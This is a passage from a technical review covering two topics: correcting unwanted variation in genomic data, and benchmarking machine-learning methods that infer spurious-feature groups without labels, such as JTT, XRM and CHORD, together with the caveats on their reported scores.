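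Choosing the wrong number of factors does more damage when the target is unobserved. Naive RUV-2 used 20 factors on the brain samples. With 40, its clustering error rose to 0.99, close to the worst possible score, because each extra factor removes everything along one more direction. With 5, it also did worse than with 20, except when the clustering used very few genes.

Analysts often choose the number of factors by looking at plots. In a *relative log expression* plot, each sample has a box showing how far its genes are from their typical values across all samples. Most genes should be near zero, so a shifted or unusually tall box suggests leftover unwanted variation. The Rett syndrome analysts already knew that the mix of cells in each sample was one unwanted influence, so they could choose the smallest number of factors that stopped the samples from clustering by cell mix, which was two.

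Jacob and colleagues caution that settings that work well for one known factor may not suit another. The settings that helped them recover sex in the brain data were not the best for recovering brain region.

### Overconfidence after correction

Testing cleaned data can produce false discoveries even from pure noise. Nygaard and colleagues followed the worked example in the user guide for ComBat's software, including its instruction to preserve group differences, but replaced the gene measurements with random numbers. The final test still produced far too many small p-values.

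The size of the problem depends on how unevenly the groups are spread across batches. Suppose one batch has one A sample for every five B samples, and another has the reverse. With the weights $\nu_i$ from the tumour example, the study contains only five ninths of the information the later test assumes. The usual test statistic, $F$, is therefore about 1.8 times too large. In a big study, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% becomes about 14%, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 37 in 10,000. The second figure matters more in genomics, where researchers test thousands of genes and look for very small p-values.

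Collecting more samples in the same proportions doesn't remove the excess of small p-values. It persisted when Nygaard and colleagues simulated this allocation with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, adding batch effects to a tenth of 20,000 genes.

Their reanalysis of the multiple sclerosis drug data, which reduced the number of differing genes from 2,011 to 11, is more dramatic but harder to interpret. The original team told them that it had preprocessed the data differently and had counted two readings of each sample as separate observations, which alone strongly affects the results.

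When the batches are recorded, one-step correction avoids the problem by including them in the final model. RUV-2 also includes its estimated factors in the final model but, unlike RUVB, treats them as exact.

### Single cells and artificial replicates

Newer experiments measure gene activity in individual cells. To compare patients, researchers usually add up the counts from all cells of one type in each blood sample, which produces *pseudobulk* data. Prieto León, De Troyer and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, tested RUV methods on such data from healthy people and people with lupus, an autoimmune disease. The laboratory had processed the samples in four rounds. Among the 85 samples the researchers used to study the disease, those from two of the rounds all came from healthy people.

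An analysis that ignored the rounds found 1,727 genes whose expression differed between patients and healthy people in one type of immune cell. Of these, 1,012 also differed between rounds in a separate set of healthy people, so many of them were probably false positives.

The positive controls did not reveal this, because an analysis that reports thousands of genes will include most of the right ones. Prieto León and colleagues used 100 genes that earlier lupus studies had identified and that respond to interferon, an immune signal. The analysis that ignored the rounds detected 92 of them in at least one cell type, more than any corrected analysis. Including the round in the model reduced the number to 82.

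They also ran RUV-III, which combines replicates with control genes, using two different lists of controls. The two versions detected 86 and 88 of the interferon genes. But in the same type of immune cell, one version reported 127 genes that no other analysis found, and the other reported 112 such genes. Prieto León and colleagues conclude that at least one of the lists was wrong for these blood cells.

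To measure false positives directly, they divided healthy people into two mock treatment groups and simulated effects in 10% of genes, repeating this 100 times. When the groups were balanced across the processing rounds, RUV-2 performed about as well as a model given the rounds. RUV-4, with five factors, produced too many false positives. They note that other researchers have usually used more factors with RUV-4, but that this leaves less data for estimating the effects. The dissertation's finding that RUV-4 is insensitive to the number of factors may therefore not hold for studies of this size.

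They then made the mock treatment correlate with the processing round. RUV-2 and RUV-III controlled false positives as long as the hidden factors were estimated separately for each cell type or from all the pseudobulk samples together. Merging the cell types within each blood sample before estimating the factors weakened the real signal. The model that included the recorded processing rounds gave too many false positives until the researchers added a term allowing the treatment's effect to differ by ethnicity.

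RUV-III needs replicates, and the healthy samples from one processing round had none. Prieto León and colleagues therefore constructed artificial ones:

1. Group cells that share a cell type, disease status and ethnicity.
2. Within each group, separate the cells by processing round.
3. From each round, draw random cells with replacement, as many as an average sample contains, and add up their counts.

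RUV-III then treats artificial samples from the same biological group as replicates, so differences between rounds count as unwanted. This allows every gene to serve as a control. In the simulations with a correlated treatment, RUV-III with artificial replicates kept false positives closer to the intended rate than the model with recorded rounds did when neither included the ethnicity term, and the two performed about equally well when it was included. On the lupus data, RUV-III detected 82 of the interferon genes, as many as the model with recorded rounds, while reporting fewer genes overall.

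Creating the artificial replicates requires labels for the biology and at least one recorded technical factor, here the processing round. The replicates can help an analyst find further hidden factors that vary along with the recorded one. Using them also requires assuming that cells with the same labels are biologically interchangeable across rounds. If the healthy people in one round happened to have more infections than those in another, RUV-III would remove their immune response as unwanted variation.

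## Benchmarks for methods that guess the groups

Testing a method that guesses groups requires data whose true groups are known. Researchers take a dataset with labels for the spurious feature, hide those labels from the training method, and then use them to compute worst-group accuracy. Jacob and colleagues tested their gene corrections similarly, by hiding the sex of the tissue donors and checking whether clustering recovered it. Machine learning papers usually compare a method with standard training and with group DRO trained on the true groups.

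Most of these papers use three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. In CelebA, the usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender, since few of the men in its photographs are blond. In MultiNLI, introduced earlier as MNLI, contradictory sentence pairs often contain a word such as "never" or "nothing", so negation is the spurious feature. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic identities, such as a religion.

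Inputs and labels alone cannot determine which feature is spurious, so every method must rely on an assumption about how to recognize one. The methods below differ mainly in that assumption.

### Learned first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found that a correlation in the training data does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the target. They colored handwritten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had the color assigned to that digit. A network trained to read the digit scored 50.3% on test images where color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to name the color instead, it scored 99.97%.

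The harmful cases also looked different during training. The loss on matching examples quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only later. Learning from Failure (LfF) uses this difference. It trains two networks side by side, the first of them deliberately biased by a loss called generalized cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

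where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q=0.5$, an example at $p_y=0.81$ keeps 90% of its usual pull on the network, and one at $p_y=0.01$ keeps 10%. The network therefore goes on improving at whatever it already finds easy and mostly ignores the exceptions.

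The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has the weight

$$\mathcal{W}(x)=\frac{L_B(x)}{L_B(x)+L_D(x)}$$

where $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the losses of the biased and the second network. If the losses on a waterbird on land are 2 and 0.5, its weight is 0.8. For a waterbird on water with losses of 0.02 and 0.5, the weight is about 0.04.

Deliberately biasing the first network was essential. With that bias, the second network reached 74.0% on the colored digits. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with an ordinary loss instead, the second reached 49.9%, no better than standard training. The ordinary network had partly learned the shapes as well, so its losses no longer distinguished the conflicting examples from the rest.

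LfF needs some conflicting examples, and it needs the network to learn the spurious feature first. Nam and colleagues describe the second requirement as a "yes/no type of knowledge", which is much easier to supply than a label for every image but still has to come from outside the data.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure, JTT:

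1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes over the data.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$.
3. Train a new model in which every example in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times.

The second model minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The first model has to stop early, because a fully trained network can classify every training image correctly and leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues stopped after 60 passes and set $\lambda$ to 100. JTT assumes that a model at this stage gets mostly conflicting examples wrong.

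Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 50 are conflicting, and the first model misclassifies 40 of those and 20 others. If each misclassified example then counts 20 times, the 60 errors have a total weight of 1,200, and the other 940 examples bring the total to 2,140. The conflicting examples account for $40\times20+10=810$ of that total, so their share rises from 5% to about 38%.

Now suppose that some labels are wrong and the error set contains 120 other examples instead of 20. The conflicting examples still have a weight of 810, but the total is now 4,040, so their share is only about 20%. A larger $\lambda$ hardly helps because the share can never exceed the fraction of the error set that is conflicting, which is 67% in the first case and 25% in the second.

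Real error sets are less pure than the one in the first case. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the worst group (waterbirds on land), but that group made up only 19.1% of the error set. The worst group made up 9.4% of the error set on CelebA and 2.2% on MultiNLI.

Some of the other errors also helped. Liu and colleagues' figures for each group imply that more than half of the Waterbirds error set was waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right label. Waterbirds are less than a quarter of the training images, so the first model tended to misclassify them on any background. When Liu and colleagues removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used the true labels to give extra weight to all the conflicting examples and no others, it reached only 75.9%. On Waterbirds, then, JTT works partly by correcting an imbalance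 between the two labels that is unrelated to backgrounds.

This is even clearer on CivilComments, where the error set was almost entirely toxic comments. For every identity, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well on this dataset as group DRO, so a good score is weak evidence that a method has found the demographic groups.

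JTT computes its error set once. When Liu and colleagues instead recomputed the set while training the second model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% with updates every 10 passes and 88.6% with updates every 50. They could not fully explain why a fixed set works better, or why partly trained models rely so consistently on the spurious features in these datasets.

### Environments and clusters

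EIIL, by Creager and colleagues, also starts from a trained reference model, but looks for the division of the data that makes this model look least stable. It gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, holds the reference model $\tilde\Phi$ fixed, and solves

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_e\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\|_{w=1}$$

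IRM looks for a model that has a small penalty across given environments. EIIL uses the same penalty in reverse, holding a reference model fixed and looking for environments that make the penalty large. Suppose the reference model uses only the background and is 95% confident. It should be more confident on images where the background matches the bird, and should predict the opposite on the rest. Creager and colleagues prove that for a model of this kind, separating matching from conflicting examples violates invariance as much as possible. A second model then trains on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

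The objective has other equally good solutions. Among images to which the reference model gives the same confidence, the best division puts all the waterbirds in one environment and all the landbirds in the other, and either species can go in either environment. Depending on which environment gets the waterbirds at each confidence level, the result can separate the model's errors from its correct answers or separate the two species. A search that ends near the second solution would produce very unequal label proportions, like those Chen and colleagues found when they ran EIIL on MNLI.

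On Waterbirds, group DRO with environments inferred by EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. Reference models that had not finished training gave better environments, which fits the idea that models learn the background first. On CivilComments, EIIL in effect divided the data into errors and non-errors, as JTT does, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues mislabeled fewer than 10% of the Colored MNIST examples, shape predicted the label better than color, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. EIIL also failed in Lin and colleagues' test, where color was the reliable feature.

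Nimit Sohoni and colleagues introduced GEORGE in 2020. As Creager and colleagues describe it, the method infers hidden subclasses within each label and uses them as the groups for group DRO. It finds the subclasses by clustering examples according to the trained model's internal features. This does not require the model to make errors, so GEORGE could in principle find the waterbirds on land even after the model has memorized them.

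The method relies on the groups forming separate clusters, but clusters can also form around features that aren't spurious. In Waterbirds, for example, clustering could sort the waterbirds by species into gulls, pelicans and mallards, leaving the backgrounds mixed within each cluster. Group DRO would then give more weight to whichever species had the highest error. Clustering can also easily miss the smallest group, since only 56 of the 1,113 training waterbirds are on land.

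### A second dataset for comparison

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier whose output $\hat y_s$ is a guess at the spurious feature. It minimizes

$$H(y,\hat y_s)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\big)$$

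The first term is a cross-entropy, which is small when the guess predicts the label well in the training data. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how much the relation between guess and label changes from the training data to the comparison data. The assumption is that a spurious feature predicts the label well in one dataset and differently in another.

For example, suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and 50% of the comparison images, and the labels are balanced in both sets. The KL term is then 0.49 for a classifier that tracks the background and zero for one that tracks the bird. If the match rate in the comparison images were 90%, the term for the classifier that tracks the background would be only 0.017. The term also grows if the mix of labels differs between the datasets, even for a classifier that tracks the bird.

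GIC's comparison data can be a validation set, unlabeled test images or a resampled version of the training set. Han and Zou present the method as needing no additional information, but the first two options do add some. Knowing which dataset an image came from is a kind of environment label, and the earlier proofs show how much that can help. This label is especially useful in Waterbirds because the validation images have evenly split backgrounds within each class. Resampling the training set adds no information, but Han and Zou use a trained model's errors to do it, so this version of GIC depends on the same assumption as JTT.

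GIC's guesses can be used with several training methods, and the best results came from *Mixup*, which here blends two images that have the same label but different spurious features. On CelebA, Mixup's worst-group accuracy was 89.4% with GIC's groups, 84.9% with EIIL's and 80.6% with groups inferred from a standard model's errors. But on Waterbirds, the choice of training method made more difference than the choice of groups. Worst-group accuracy with GIC's groups ranged from 80.2% using group DRO to 86.3% using Mixup, while Mixup with EIIL's groups reached 85.7%.

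### Results before 2025

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Liu and colleagues report the first three rows and the last, and Han and Zou report the other two. Every method's settings were chosen using group labels in a validation set.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
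| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| EIIL | 77.2 | 81.7 | – | 67.0 |
| GIC with Mixup | 86.3 | 89.4 | – | 72.5 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. It did worst on MultiNLI, where it closed about half the gap and its error set was the least pure.

The baseline in the Waterbirds column varies widely, so those results need caution. Han and Zou list standard training at 62.6% and Creager and colleagues list it at 60.3%, but Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% after a wider search over settings. Compared with that 85.5%, LfF and EIIL did worse and JTT did about one point better. CelebA gives firmer evidence that guessing the groups helps, since JTT, EIIL and GIC each improve on standard training by more than 30 points.

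### Distance from the class average

More recent methods usually correct only the last step of the trained network. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called NSF (neutralizing spurious features), which looks for examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's average.

They justify it with a simple model of the data. The label $y$ and the spurious feature $a$ are each 1 or −1, and they match with probability $\rho$. Each example is a list of numbers, $[Ba,\ y,\ \text{noise}]$, where $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature. The average of class $y$ is then $[(2\rho-1)By,\ y,\ 0]$. Working out the distances shows that a conflicting example is closer to the wrong class average exactly when

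$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

while a matching example is always closer to its own.

With $\rho=0.95$, $B=2$, waterbirds and water coded as 1, and landbirds and land coded as −1, the average waterbird is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird is at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1), so its squared distance is 14.4 from the waterbird average and 4.0 from the landbird average. The method marks it as an outlier because it is closer to the landbird average. At $\rho=0.95$, the method detects such examples for any $B$ above about 1.05, but at $\rho=0.6$ the spurious feature has to be more than 2.2 times as strong as the reliable one. NSF therefore assumes that spurious features are strong enough to place conflicting examples closer to another class.

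The method has four steps:

1. Split each class into outliers and the rest.
2. Average the two subsets' means, giving both equal weight. In the example, the mean of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), which no longer contains the background.
3. Learn one scaling factor per feature, shared by all classes, that moves every example towards this neutral mean. The best factor is 0 for the spurious feature and 1 for the reliable one.
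4. Retrain the final layer on equal numbers of outliers and other examples, leaving out any outliers that the scaling did not return to their own class.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 87.9% with the rescaled features alone, to 86.9% with resampling alone, and to 91.4% with both. The correction takes seconds once the network is trained. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments.

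Li and colleagues also tested NSF on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset in which the model must classify patients as ill or not ill. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to the 74.5% that group DRO reached using the true groups, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker spurious features.

### Second opinions from other networks

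An outlier in one network's features may just be a picture of an odd-looking bird. A group with several of the same members later published CHORD (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*), which checks whether the same division of the data appears in the features of other networks. The paper calls each set of features a *view*. For images, the extra views come from six networks that other researchers had trained for different purposes, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Another view is the target network's own features, rescaled so that directions with little variation count for more.

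Each view uses NSF's distance rule to split every class into outliers and the rest. CHORD then tests each split in the features of the target model, the model being corrected. It computes neutral means from the split, fits the scaling factors, and keeps only the examples that were outliers in the target model and return to their own class after scaling. If a view split the birds by something the target model doesn't use, few examples should pass.

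The examples that pass get a weight from each view that found them:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v\ \text{found}\ i}\frac{1}{K_v\,n_{v,y_i}}$$

Here $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of views in use, $K_v$ is the number of classes in which view $v$ found any examples, and $n_{v,y_i}$ is how many it found in the class of example $i$. Suppose two views each found examples in both classes, and the first found 20 waterbirds while the second found 10. A waterbird that only the first view found has a weight of 0.0125, and one that both found has a weight of 0.0375. CHORD retrains the final layer on batches in which half the examples are drawn from those the views found, in proportion to their weights, and half from the majority. It then discards the other networks.

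The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, as reported in the CHORD paper. Evidential Alignment is another 2025 method that doesn't use group labels. For each competing method, Li and colleagues used the better of the published result and their own reproduction.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| NSF | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
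| Evidential Alignment | 92.2 | 84.4 | 74.5 | 80.2 |
| CHORD | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

CHORD matches or beats group DRO on three of the four datasets, but its ten-point lead on CivilComments is misleading. That group DRO result comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the method on four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity, but scored it on a different set of 16 overlapping groups. CHORD leads Evidential Alignment by less than one point on three of the datasets. Its lead is clearly larger only on CelebA, where an older method, CnC, had already reached 88.8%.

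Tests with random splits show how much the other networks contribute. On CelebA, the target model's features alone gave 82% to 84% accuracy. When Li and colleagues added a single view and replaced its split with a random one, CHORD reached 83.4% with its check on the examples and 77.1% without it. When they randomized all six outside views, accuracy fell to 75.3% even with the check. The check can filter out one bad view, but several at once still lower accuracy, which matters in specialized fields where nobody has trained suitable networks.

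NSF and CHORD both fit on the validation images without using their group labels, but the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are evenly split. With $\rho=0.5$, the condition in NSF's model can't hold for any $B$, so the proof doesn't explain why either method works on this dataset. The even split could account for part of the improvement, because a final layer retrained on such images is less likely to rely on the background. It is unlikely to account for all of it, since NSF reached only 74.0% when random groups replaced the inferred ones. CelebA is a better test here too, because its validation set has nearly the same group proportions as its training set.

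### What the true labels still add

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between guessed and true groups. The researchers train an image generator that describes each picture by a small set of separate concepts. They then train a simple classifier on those concepts and treat the ones that most strongly drive its predictions as spurious. This again assumes that a biased model relies on the spurious feature. The selected concepts supply a guessed label for every image, and a second stage uses these labels to remove the spurious information from the features of a large pretrained network.

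To measure how good the guesses were, Zhao and colleagues ran a version of the second stage with three sets of labels, keeping the settings the same. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| | Random labels | Guessed labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 | 83.3 | 90.4 |
| CelebA | 68.5 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 88.4 | 92.8 |

True group labels improved results by about seven percentage points on Waterbirds and one on CelebA. The full method, which also uses groups from an earlier technique called XRM, reached 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. CPT, a method trained with true groups, reached 93.5% and 92.0%.

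These figures are not directly comparable with CHORD's main results because the networks differ. Zhao and colleagues used ViT-B/16, and with a network of that type CHORD scored 89.4% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA. That comparison is still not exact, because Zhao and colleagues used validation group labels to choose which version of the model to keep, while CHORD kept the last one.

### Features that already had names

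All of these scores measure reliance on spurious features identified before testing. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy among four combinations of bird and background. If the photographs also had a watermark that matched the species in both the training and test images, a model could rely on the watermark and do well in all four groups. Removing that dependency would not improve the model's score and might lower it.

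The choice of datasets also favors these methods. Liu and colleagues picked four on which earlier researchers had seen standard training do badly on some groups. The first model is known to rely on the spurious feature in such datasets, as JTT, LfF and EIIL require, but an overseer with a new dataset can't be sure that it will. Liu and colleagues say their own method still requires the user "to be aware of any spurious correlations", because someone has to define the groups in the validation set.

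Even a named feature may not be exactly the one the model uses. Han and Zou examined the CelebA photographs whose gender GIC guessed wrong. In 91.7% of them, GIC had labeled a short-haired woman as a man, and the rest were long-haired men labeled as women. These count as errors on the benchmark, but if the hair-color model was relying on hair length, GIC's groups might describe the dependency better than the official ones do. Han and Zou suggest this helps explain why Mixup did slightly better on CelebA with GIC's groups than with the true ones.

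Heat maps of what influenced a model's prediction also can't show whether a correction worked unless someone has decided what the model should predict. *Let Samples Speak* uses such maps on two image datasets. On Waterbirds, the influence moved from the background to the bird. On CelebA, it moved from the hair to the face, which the paper describes as an improvement, with hair color as the bias. That would make sense for a model that predicts gender, which the paper also tests. But the main CelebA task is to recognize hair color, and for that task the shift would mean that the correction had made the model worse.

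The CHORD paper includes a test that comes closer to the problem of an unnamed factor. A model had to recognize emotions in CREMA-D, a collection of recordings of actors speaking. Li and colleagues trained it once and then scored it under five definitions of the groups, based on sex, race, two divisions by age, and sex and race combined. CHORD improved worst-group accuracy under all five definitions, raising the mean from 59.6% to 67.0%, without lowering average accuracy.

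They also trained group DRO separately with the true labels for each definition. It averaged 59.2% when scored on the definition it was trained on, slightly below standard training. They ran it only once per definition and did not tune it, so poor settings may explain the low score. Alternatively, none of these attributes may have been the spurious feature behind the errors. In that case, CHORD reduced the model's reliance on something else that varies with age, sex and race, and the test cannot identify what it was.

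## Audits of what those benchmarks take for granted

Researchers obtained most of the benchmark scores for methods that guess the groups with help that someone working with a new dataset would lack. They usually chose each method's settings using the true groups, every group had at least a few training images, and the tests covered only a single spurious feature. When several teams repeated the tests without one of these advantages, scores often fell sharply.

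### Choosing settings without group labels

Training of JTT's first model has to stop before the model memorizes the conflicting examples, but not so early that its errors are close to random. Researchers usually try several stopping points and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Measuring that accuracy requires group labels, which the method was supposed to avoid needing.

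*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the stopping point matters on Waterbirds. When group DRO used groups inferred from a trained model's errors, worst-group accuracy was 79% with the ideal stopping point and 68% without it. Standard training scored 61%, so more than half of the gain from inferring the groups depended on stopping at the right time. Group DRO with the true groups scored 87%.

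They also compiled scores for earlier methods tuned with and without group labels in the validation set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, first with those labels and then without them. Many of the figures come from other papers.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 / 70.4 | 47.2 / 63.3 | 67.9 / 70.7 |
| LfF | 78.0 / 75.0 | 77.2 / 53.0 | 70.2 / 57.3 |
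| EIIL | 78.7 / 64.5 | 77.8 / 41.7 | 70.0 / 64.7 |
| JTT | 86.7 / 71.2 | 81.1 / 48.3 | 72.6 / 65.1 |

Without the labels, JTT lost 33 points on CelebA. All three methods for guessing groups then did worse than standard training on both CelebA and MultiNLI. (Standard training seems to improve on CelebA without labels, but its two figures come from different experiments.)

Group labels can also improve the results of standard training. Tsirigotis and colleagues list its scores as 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA without group labels, and 86.7% and 77.8% when validation labels guide the choice of model. The latter scores are close to JTT's published results, and Idrissi and colleagues' well-tuned baseline also came close to JTT's published result on Waterbirds.

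### A self-supervised model as a stand-in

Tsirigotis and colleagues' own method, uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment), replaces the missing group labels with another model's predictions. It uses these predictions to train the main network and choose its settings.

The stand-in starts with *self-supervised learning*, in which a network learns from unlabeled images by solving a task built from the images themselves, such as recognizing that two altered images come from the same picture. The researchers then freeze this network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the label. This classifier has little capacity to memorize exceptions, so it should keep getting the conflicting examples wrong however long it trains. The researchers use its prediction, $\hat y_{\text{bias}}$, as a guess at the spurious feature.

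The main network starts from the same pretrained features and trains with

$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(h(x)_y+\eta\log\hat p(y\mid \hat y_{\text{bias}})\big)$$

where $h(x)_y$ is the network's score for label $y$, $\hat p$ is an estimate from the training data of how common each label is for a given stand-in prediction, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and 95% of the images that the stand-in calls landbirds really are landbirds. For any such image, the added term gives "landbird" a head start of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. The network gains little by learning the background, because the head start already accounts for it. To classify a waterbird on land correctly, it has to find enough evidence in the bird to overcome those 2.9 points. After training, the researchers drop the added term and use $h$ alone.

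To choose settings, they sort the validation images by true label and stand-in prediction, which gives four cells for the birds. They compute the main network's accuracy in each cell and use either the average or, when there are few classes, the lowest as the score. The score is useful only if the stand-in tends to misclassify the images that go against the correlation between the label and the confounding factor. On a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions that correlated with the label, the score's correlation with the true group-balanced accuracy was 0.82 with a self-supervised stand-in and 0.69 with an ordinary supervised one. An ordinary network can fit all the training data, and the score is then close to plain average accuracy.

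uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels at any stage. LC, a similar method that trains its biased network alongside the main one and uses validation labels, reached 90.5% and 88.1%.

### Twins that copy each other's mistakes

XRM (cross-risk minimization), by Pezeshki and colleagues, avoids the stopping problem by judging each training image with a network that never trained on it. The procedure has five steps:

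1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network, or *twin*, on each.
2. At every training step, have each twin predict the labels of the other's images.
3. Where a prediction is confident, change the image's label to match it, with a probability that rises with the confidence.
4. After training, put an example in one environment if either twin gets its original label wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right.
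5. Combine the environments with the class labels to form groups, and train a new model on them with a method such as group DRO.

With $n$ classes and a predicted class of probability $p$, the chance of changing the label is

$$\Big(p-\frac1n\Big)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

For two classes this is $2p-1$. If one twin is 90% sure that a waterbird on land is a landbird, the label changes with probability 0.8. At 60% confidence, the probability is 0.2. The other twin then trains on this picture as a landbird, which makes it rely more on the background, and its predictions reinforce the same reliance in the first twin. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Without this feedback, each twin would classify about half of the smallest group correctly, and the conflicting examples would be spread across both environments.

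They choose the settings for the twins that leave the most labels different from the originals at the end of training. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels closely tracked the worst-group accuracy that group DRO later reached. Nearly all the changed labels belonged to the two small groups, and the number eventually levelled off, so the exact stopping point no longer mattered. Validation images also go through step 4, which provides groups for tuning the final model.

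The paper's headline figure for XRM on Waterbirds is 87%, equal to group DRO with true groups. Its averages over ten runs are slightly lower:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | No groups | XRM's groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | 67.8 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| MultiNLI | 68.9 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| CivilComments | 65.5 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 10.0 | 69.5 | 10.2 |

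All three columns use group DRO, but the first uses class labels as the groups. Averaged over the paper's seven datasets, XRM's groups beat the human ones by 77.3% to 70.8%. Without Colored MNIST, though, the human groups lead by about two points. The environments supplied with Colored MNIST suit group DRO poorly, probably because color predicts the label better than shape does in both. XRM instead separated out the digits whose colors were unusual for their label.

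XRM still assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the reliable one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested four versions of Colored MNIST and found that XRM worked when the reliable feature was more complex than the spurious one, while standard training worked when it was simpler. They accept Lin and colleagues' proof that training data alone cannot show which case applies. Counting changed labels doesn't help, because the count measures how much the twins rely on an easy feature, whether or not it is unwanted. A mislabeled image can also cause a confident mistake by the twin that did not train on it, and other researchers use nearly the same signal to find labeling errors.

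### Whether the ranking survives

*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) compares methods under several levels of access to group labels. The paper's own method, GERNE, computes the training gradient on two batches, one with a weaker spurious correlation than the other, and moves the model further in the direction of the difference between the two gradients. When the true groups are unavailable, it uses a trained model's confidence to form the batches.

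Asaad and colleagues also selected models without group labels for the validation set, using accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst group. GERNE's score hardly changed on Waterbirds, from 90.2% to 89.9%, but fell from 86.3% to 74.2% on CelebA. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on validation data, stayed at 89.0% on Waterbirds and fell from 86.3% to 73.7% on CelebA. Asaad and colleagues attribute the difference to the validation sets. The Waterbirds validation set has evenly split backgrounds, so worst-class accuracy already takes the conflicting examples into account, and the even split provides much of the same help as group labels. In CelebA, a model can do well on the blond class while failing on the few blond men.

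The ranking of the methods also changed. On CivilComments, GERNE scored 71.0%, the best of the methods that used only validation labels. Without those labels, it scored 63.1%, about the same as standard training, and simple reweighting by class size ranked first at 68.6%.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) report more encouraging results in *NeuronTune*. They look for internal features of a trained network that are more active when it is wrong. For each class and feature, they subtract the median activation on correctly classified validation images from the median on misclassified ones. If a feature's median is 2.0 on misclassified landbirds and 0.5 on correctly classified ones, its score is 1.5, and it may well be responding to water. They set every feature with a positive score to zero and retrain the last layer with the classes balanced. To select a model, they add up the absolute scores over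 all features and classes and prefer a high total. They support this rule with experiments.

On CelebA, switching off these features raised worst-group accuracy from 53.9% to 83.1%. The method needs examples that the network has not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues looked for the features on the training set instead, accuracy was only 58.5% on CelebA and fell from 72.1% to 42.0% on MultiNLI, probably because the network had memorized the exceptions in that set.

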